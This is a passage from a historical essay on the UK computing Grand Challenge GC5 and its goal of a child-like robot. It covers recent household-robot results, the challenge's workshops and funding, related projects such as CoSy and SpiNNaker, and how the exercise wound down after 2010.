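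The booklet's chapter on GC4, the engineering of ubiquitous computing, shows that a firmer statement was possible, because each part of its fifteen-year goal could be checked. The goal was a set of design principles that academics and professional engineers agreed on, universities taught regularly on master's courses, and several successful systems had put into practice.

In a 2005 blog post, *Predicting the Future of Computing*, Laurence Tratt criticised the whole booklet, writing that the challenges consisted mostly of "vague wishes, trivial extrapolations" of current work and recycled utopian visions. He took his examples from other challenges and did not mention GC5. His complaint about vagueness applies to the wording of GC5's target, but his complaint about extrapolation does not, since backward chaining was meant to prevent it. Tratt also thought it pointless to predict the future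 of computing, and worse to try to direct it, because the field had advanced through a kind of Darwinian selection that no small group could improve on.

### Home robots in 2025 and 2026

Counting from 2004, the target was due between 2019 and 2024, and very probably no robot had fully met it by then. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence published *π0.5*, a paper on a model that turns camera images and verbal instructions into a robot's movements. The company tested the model in three kitchens and three bedrooms in real homes that were not in its training data. The robots put items in a drawer, clothes in a laundry basket and dishes in a sink, and many of the tasks took two to five minutes. These are among the easier chores that Sloman had in mind. *π0.5* describes the results as going well beyond those of earlier models of this type.

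Of the tasks on Sloman's list, folding clothes has had the best results so far. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a later model that folded laundry with a pair of industrial arms, although the company had collected no folding data with those arms. The model succeeded as often as experienced human operators trying the task with the arms for the first time. A business that works with Physical Intelligence uses robots to fold clothes for customers in homes and laundromats, though remote staff sometimes intervene.

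Results with food and drink are more mixed. The π0.7 model can make espresso about as well as an earlier model the company had trained specifically for that task. The developers also asked it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, for which they had collected no demonstrations. It made a few false starts and completed only part of the task, but did much better when a person talked it through each step.

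In a model apartment in Wuhan, a robot called SeeLight S1 responded to a spoken request for breakfast by picking up bread, heating fried chicken in a microwave and serving the meal in under eight minutes. Shen and Du (2026) described the demonstration in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They wrote that the first 100 robots had already entered household testing, but a day later China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) said that free trials with 100 robots would begin in the third quarter of the year. Neither report is good evidence of how well the robot works in an ordinary home.

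SeeLight S1 also loaded a dishwasher in the model apartment. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) tested several methods of adapting a general robot model to new household tasks in simulation. Every method, including the paper's own, scored 0% on loading a dishwasher. A successful demonstration in one kitchen is therefore weak evidence that robots can do the job in others.

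Robots have also become better at moving around a room and using their hands. In July 2026 Google DeepMind announced a model that can control a whole humanoid body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid that, given a single instruction, walked to a table, picked up a watering can, carried it to some shelves and put it in a bin at the bottom. Finer work was less reliable. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the system unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but tied a rubbish bag in only 44% and sealed a ziplock bag in 40%. Opening a packet of biscuits may be about as difficult as tying or sealing a bag.

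The Next Web judged that such robots were still far from ready for the home, but some companies disagreed. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026), a Reuters report from October, described a San Francisco company that was betting on humanoids to clean cluttered homes.

Several items on Sloman's list remain open. When they announced these models, neither Physical Intelligence nor Google reported a test in which a robot used a kettle, carried a tray of tea on a staircase, or looked after a disabled person. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* explains that the system stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and restarts it only when the area is clear. This is a sensible precaution, but a robot that helps a blind or disabled person would often have to work within reach of them.

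The developers of these robots did not follow any of the three plans discussed for GC5. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on data from many kinds of robot and on videos of people, and the model also draws on text and images from the web. It learned from records of adult activity, not by growing up like a child. This gives some support to Tratt's view that planners could not foresee the best route. It also shows that general learning methods can make considerable progress on chores, though they used far more recorded human experience than any newborn has. Sloman's doubts about an artificial newborn therefore remain largely untested.

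### Doing the chores and understanding them

Sloman would not have accepted the chores alone as success. In his slides he complained that the robots of 2002 looked incompetent when a task differed even slightly from what their makers had programmed. They could not wonder what would happen if they did something else, and did not know their own limitations or why they acted as they did.

Google's system partly addresses this complaint. It has one model for movement and another, Gemini Robotics ER 2, for reasoning. The reasoning model talks with people, plans tasks that last several minutes, follows their progress and tries to correct steps that fail. Parada described a new benchmark that measures whether a reasoning model can predict that a task is impossible and ask for human help when it is uncertain. The split between the two models resembles that between the reactive and deliberative layers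 of H-CogAff, and the monitoring of progress is somewhat like meta-management.

A robot built this way could explain why it was walking to the shelf, and its answer could be accurate because the reasoning model that gave the answer had also made the plan. It would be less able to explain why its hand closed around the watering can in a particular way. The movement model chose that action, so the reasoning model's explanation might be a guess. This alone would not disqualify the robot, since Sloman allowed for the same gap in H-CogAff.

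A good explanation is also weaker evidence of understanding than it would have been in 2004. A language model trained on what people have written about ladders can explain why loose rungs are dangerous, even if this knowledge has no effect on how the robot behaves. Sloman's scenarios partly address this problem by testing action and explanation together. The robot must both refuse to climb the unsafe ladder and explain the danger, and its makers must not have trained it on that case.

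Current benchmarks come closer to Sloman's ordinary scenarios than to his meta-scenarios. *RoboCasa365* (2026), for example, has 365 everyday tasks in 2,500 simulated kitchens, about the scale he had in mind. Its tasks require a robot to move around and handle objects. To test everything Sloman wanted, researchers would also have to ask the robot why it chose one way of doing a task over another, then change the kitchen to see whether its actions fitted its answer.

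## Meetings, funding and what became of GC5 after 2004

At the start of 2005, GC5 had a website, a mailing list and a chapter in a booklet, but no funding of its own. Over the next five years, its supporters held three main public events and several smaller workshops, relying heavily on European funding.

BCS (2005) summarised a February 2005 debate in which some computer scientists doubted that their field should attempt the problem, suggesting that the brain might be too hard and that ants might be a better place to start. Computer scientists had already asked neuroscientists how human memory works, hoping to apply the answer to computers, but the neuroscientists did not know.

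### Edinburgh in 2005 and Bristol in 2006

The first main event was Sloman's tutorial at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Edinburgh on 30 and 31 July 2005. It was the only one of the 17 tutorials in IJCAI's *Tutorial Programme* to run for two days. Seven researchers spoke about learning and representation in animals and robots, especially in systems that combine several kinds of learning and representation. A two-hour panel then discussed the main unsolved problems.

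In UKCRC's 2010 report *Symposium on AI-Inspired Biology*, Sloman recorded that the money came from BT, IBM, the medical software company InferMed and a British AI society, the SSAISB. CoSy, a European robotics project in which Sloman took part, organised the tutorial. UKCRC describes a workshop on natural and artificial cognition, held in Oxford in June 2007, as directly inspired by the tutorial.

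The second main event took place in Bristol on 3 and 4 April 2006, as part of the SSAISB's annual convention (AISB). This one was explicitly about GC5. The EU-funded research network euCognition paid for it. In the call for posters, Sloman and his fellow organisers preferred analyses of long-term requirements to reports on systems under development. They also hoped to attract PhD students with interesting ideas about how to make long-term progress.

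Several speakers nevertheless described particular machines. Denham presented COLAMN, a project to design a computer based on the layered circuits of the neocortex, the subject of his 2002 submission to the exercise. Furber, Temple and Brown argued for a computer that would simulate spiking neurons. They wanted to treat the neurons as components and find systematic ways to assemble them into useful circuits, guided but not bound by neuroscientists' findings.

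Jeffrey Krichmar and Gerald Edelman, from the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, set out principles for "brain-based devices", robots controlled by a simulated nervous system. They thought such a robot should categorize signals from its sensors without instruction and have a body to explore with. Sloman had not expected brain models and robots to merge during GC5. Krichmar and Edelman had already merged them on a small scale, although their robots did far simpler things than a child does.

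### Who paid for research on brains and minds

GC5 had no dedicated funding. In his slides, Sloman said that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main public funder of British computing research, acknowledged the grand challenges but would judge any related proposal on its merits. Researchers could still use GC5 as a label, and some grant proposals and job advertisements already mentioned it.

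Sventek (2006) explained in *UK Research Grand Challenges* that a challenge was supposed to begin with an EPSRC network grant of £25,000 to £50,000 for workshops where participants could agree on their main ideas. Once the challenge had matured, the steering committee hoped to persuade EPSRC to create a larger programme for it.

Researchers in ubiquitous computing, which concerns computers built into everyday surroundings, were very successful at getting funding. Morris Sloman of Imperial College London described their experience in the proceedings of the 2008 conference, edited by Kavanagh and Hall. His group obtained £63,000 for a network that ran from 2003 to 2006. In May 2003 they asked EPSRC for about £10 million, and two months later EPSRC announced a programme on wired and wireless intelligent networked systems (WINES). Its first two calls provided more than £16 million for 13 projects,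 and a third call in March 2008 offered another £7 million, bringing the total to about £23 million.

The ubiquitous computing researchers had a head start. Seven or eight universities were already collaborating in the field before the grand challenges began, with funding from 2000, and in 2001 the government had launched a related programme for companies. Morris Sloman advised the other challenges that a network was essential, with six to ten active people willing to organise things. GC5 had a few such people, but they came from fields with little history of working together. It also had less to offer a government that wanted a return on its research spending, since Aaron Sloman insisted that applications were not the main point.

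The European Commission was more receptive. In June 2003 it published the first call of its Cognitive Systems programme, asking for machines with bodies that could perceive, understand and interact with their surroundings. The call emphasised whole systems and how their functions relate, which is close to Sloman's argument for integration, but it did not require brain-like mechanisms. Colette Maloney, a Commission official, explained that applications were meant to raise research questions and demonstrate the impact of new ideas.

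According to Sloman, the programme began with €25 million over four years, and a further call with a deadline in March 2005 offered about €50 million. In 2010 he gave a figure of about €400 million for its continuation under the next EU research budget. This money supported researchers in many countries, so comparing it directly with WINES would exaggerate the difference, but many British groups did apply for it.

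That helps to explain the lack of interest among leading British AI researchers, which Sloman had complained about in his slides. The other challenges had similar difficulties. Asked in 2008 how much of the British computing research community was involved in any of them, Milner said not much more than 30%, and Hall thought it was probably less. She described the rest as sceptical and said many people could find no challenge that covered their research.

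Sloman's complaint became less accurate over time. The committee in the BCS list includes the well-known AI researchers Murray Shanahan, Anthony Cohn and Stephen Muggleton, although joining a committee is a much smaller commitment than redirecting a laboratory.

### CoSy

In his slides, Sloman proposed building GC5 around recently funded projects. He named Denham's EPSRC cluster project, Owen Holland's EPSRC project on machine consciousness, and the EU-funded CoSy project.

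CoSy (Cognitive Systems for Cognitive Assistants) ran from 2004 to 2008 and brought together several European universities and research institutes, including Birmingham. Its researchers wanted to build robots that combined vision, language, planning and action, and produced two demonstration systems. PlayMate was a robot arm that moved objects on a table and talked about them with a person. Explorer was a mobile robot that built a map of a building, partly by talking to the people in it. Both were less ambitious than the robot Sloman described for GC5, but they addressed the problem he cared about most, getting separate abilities to work together.

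CoSy was a response to a European call, not a product of GC5, and would probably have existed in some form without the British exercise. The two shared Sloman and his method of setting targets through scenarios. GC5 arguably gained more from the connection than CoSy did. CoSy organised GC5's first main event and, in September 2007, a workshop in Paris on natural and artificial minds that UKCRC listed among GC5's news.

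### SpiNNaker

Furber's SpiNNaker has lasted much longer. He and his colleagues at Manchester built it with partners at Southampton. According to the University of Manchester's *SpiNNaker*, the machine has over one million processors of the kind used in mobile phones. It can run networks of spiking neurons on the scale of a mouse brain in real time.

Christopherson (2022), in *SpiNNaker*, dates Furber's idea of a computer for real-time brain models to the end of the last millennium, before the grand challenges existed. Furber therefore already had the idea when he made his submission to the 2002 exercise. GC5 gave him colleagues from other disciplines and a chance to argue for the machine in Bristol, but there is no good evidence that it gave him the idea or the money to build it.

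SpiNNaker did become useful to another GC5 participant, Chris Huyck. His group at Middlesex had built CABot3, one of its agents made from simulated neurons. Middlesex University's *Projects* describes later work, funded by the European Human Brain Project, to translate CABot3 into standard neural models that could run on SpiNNaker.

A German company, SpiNNcloud, now builds large systems from a second generation of the chip, SpiNNaker2, which also has dedicated circuits for machine learning. Sandia (2025), an American national laboratory, announced in August that it had deployed one to explore how such computers could help with its nuclear deterrence work. In November SpiNNcloud (2025) announced that an American research initiative, the Neuromorphic Commons, had adopted another. The company described this second system as one of the world's four largest computers of this type, able to simulate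 more than 393 million neurons.

That is about half of one per cent of the number of neurons in a human brain, but the number may not be the main obstacle. Participants in the 2005 BCS debate had already pointed out that someone with a huge set of artificial neurons would still have to work out how to configure them to do anything in particular. SpiNNaker is a powerful tool for studying that problem but does not by itself solve it.

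### The London conference of 2008

Furber reported on GC5 at the third grand challenges conference, which had 65 participants and took place in London on 18 and 19 March 2008. He said that the steering committee still disagreed about whether the robot should match a child of three, four or five. As examples of progress, he cited humanoid robots under development around the world, relevant British and European projects, and SpiNNaker. *GC5*, the slides for his talk, lists the robots as iCub, Cronos and Domo, and also includes a computer model by Shanahan of how information might spread through the brain.

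He proposed three measures of success: the child-like robot; a better understanding of how the brain processes information, which might lead to new medical treatments; and a new kind of computer that came close to the brain in its power use and its ability to keep working when parts fail. By these measures, GC5 could partly succeed without the robot. SpiNNaker was an attempt to build such a computer.

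Asked how long it would take to build a computer that behaved like an infant, Furber replied that he had originally put dates on his plans but had decided there were too many unknowns. He said he would be "very disappointed" if there was not "something fundamentally exciting in 20 years" (by 2028). He suspected that the brain would turn out to be much simpler than people thought.

An unnamed participant was less hopeful, saying that researchers did not yet know what problems evolution had solved in producing the brain, or even what learning and emotions were. The participant expected them to learn many deep things in under 20 years, but not to build the equivalent of a child of any age, even one month, "in less than a few hundred years". The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Furber hoped for something exciting, which he did not define, while the participant was talking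 about a full equivalent of a child. Sloman's target lay somewhere between these.

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh who sat on the steering committee for the Grand Challenges, closed the conference by distinguishing community building from projects. He said that most of the challenges were still building communities through networks and workshops, and that the members of some wanted only a discussion forum. A project would need clear aims, probably milestones and regular reviews, and perhaps a shared testbed for comparing approaches. He invited the members of each challenge to consider whether it was ready to become a project and whether that would help.

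In the challenge on dependable software, eight teams had used different methods to verify a key property of the same electronic purse, a smartcard that holds money, and could then compare their results. GC5 had no comparable exercise. The work that Furber reported had its own funding and aims, and nobody had designed it to let groups compare results. Sloman's scored scenarios might have served as a common test, but CoSy was the only project he named as using the approach.

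GC5 was also short of people to run it. In April 2008 Shanahan stepped down as chair of its committee, and Sloman agreed to take over "for the time being".

### Leicester and the proposal to stop

GC5 had its busiest spring for some years in 2010. UKCRC's *UK Computing Research Grand Challenges* (2010) lists three events: a one-day workshop on computers and minds in London on 10 March, organised by Graham White of Queen Mary; a symposium in Leicester on 31 March and 1 April; and a grand challenges conference in Edinburgh on 16 April.

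Sloman counted the Leicester symposium as the last of three main events and called it "possibly final". Like the one in Bristol, it was part of the AISB convention and had European funding, this time from euCognition's successor. Its subject was "AI-inspired biology". AI researchers had long borrowed ideas from biology, and the organisers wanted to ask what biologists could learn from people who build robots. There were eight invited speakers and seven full papers, and the philosopher Margaret Boden led the closing discussion. Attendance peaked at about 40, compared with the 60 to 100 that Morris Sloman had said was typical for ubiquitous computing events. Chappell, Hawes and colleagues (2010) published the *Proceedings of the International Symposium on AI Inspired Biology*.

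One theme was how an animal represents what things are made of. An orangutan moving through trees must judge how far each branch will bend, and Sloman thought it especially hard to explain how any system could represent such properties while shapes and positions were also changing. Participants also discussed motives that evolution might have built in, which make an animal act because its surroundings trigger the urge rather than because it expects a reward. Another topic was how a mental architecture can grow, partly controlled by genes that become active only some time after birth. Sloman complained that some researchers defined "architecture" in a way that ruled out change.

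In his report on the symposium, Sloman repeated a suggestion from the GC5 website that GC5 should give up its status as a UKCRC grand challenge. His reasons were that the challenge now seemed to be accepted internationally and that the EU was investing far more in it than EPSRC and the other British research councils seemed able to. He added that others were welcome to continue promoting it.

The dates do not support reading the first reason as a success for GC5. The Commission published its call in June 2003, only five months after the UKCRC opened the first draft of GC5 to discussion, and it must have begun planning earlier. DARPA was discussing its own programme with Sloman in November 2002, and Japanese researchers proposed their child-like robot in August 2003. Several groups had arrived at similar goals at about the same time, so the idea had international support well before 2010.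 GC5 may have influenced some later European workshops and projects through Sloman and his colleagues, but it did not start the European programme.

Sloman's second reason is more convincing. European funding grew greatly between 2003 and 2010, while GC5 never obtained a programme of its own in Britain. A researcher who wanted to build the kind of system GC5 called for had good reason to apply for European money and little to gain from a British committee without a budget. The proposal to stop therefore looks like an admission that the British exercise had become unnecessary, and perhaps also that it had failed to attract British money.

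### Leslie Smith and the end of the exercise

The UKCRC had no procedure for ending a challenge. In 2008 Milner said it would be more a case of "resting" one, because nobody had the right to cancel it. GC5 kept its status. After a presentation on it in Edinburgh in April 2010, Leslie Smith, a computer scientist at Stirling who had sat on Panel D in 2002, proposed continuing it. He accepted that the idea was now understood worldwide and that the EU was paying for much of the research, but he thought there should still be a UK hub. The BCS list names Smith as chair of the GC5 committee and does not include Sloman.

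The GC5 website, which Sloman had kept at Birmingham, moved to Stirling. There the committee declared its support for two large European bids: Henry Markram's Human Brain Project, which aimed to simulate the brain, and Paolo Dario's Robot Companions for Citizens. Together they covered both sides of GC5. In January 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project, but not Robot Companions, as one of two long-term flagship projects. By then the website was dormant. Its last proper update was on 22 October 2010, and it received only minimal corrections on 19 December 2012, with a note that the page needed updating.

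The wider exercise was fading too, after moving away from the open-ended call of 2002. Atwell (2010), in *Grand Challenges in Computing Research*, told a mailing list for linguists that the UKCRC wanted outlines for the 2010 conference that related to climate change, assisted living, security or health. GC5's household robot would have fitted under assisted living. Communications of the ACM's *Visions of the Future* (2010) reported that delegates heard innovative project proposals in Edinburgh, but no new national programme of grand challenges followed. UKCRC's *Grand Challenges* now presents the exercise as an archive, and its most recent conference report is from 2008.

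Sloman turned to the Meta-Morphogenesis project, a study of how evolution produced new forms of information processing. Wyatt and colleagues list it separately from his Cognition and Affect work. Its inspiration was Alan Turing's 1952 paper on how chemical processes create patterns in living things. In his report from Leicester, Sloman had remarked that nobody there discussed chemical mechanisms, although they could have.
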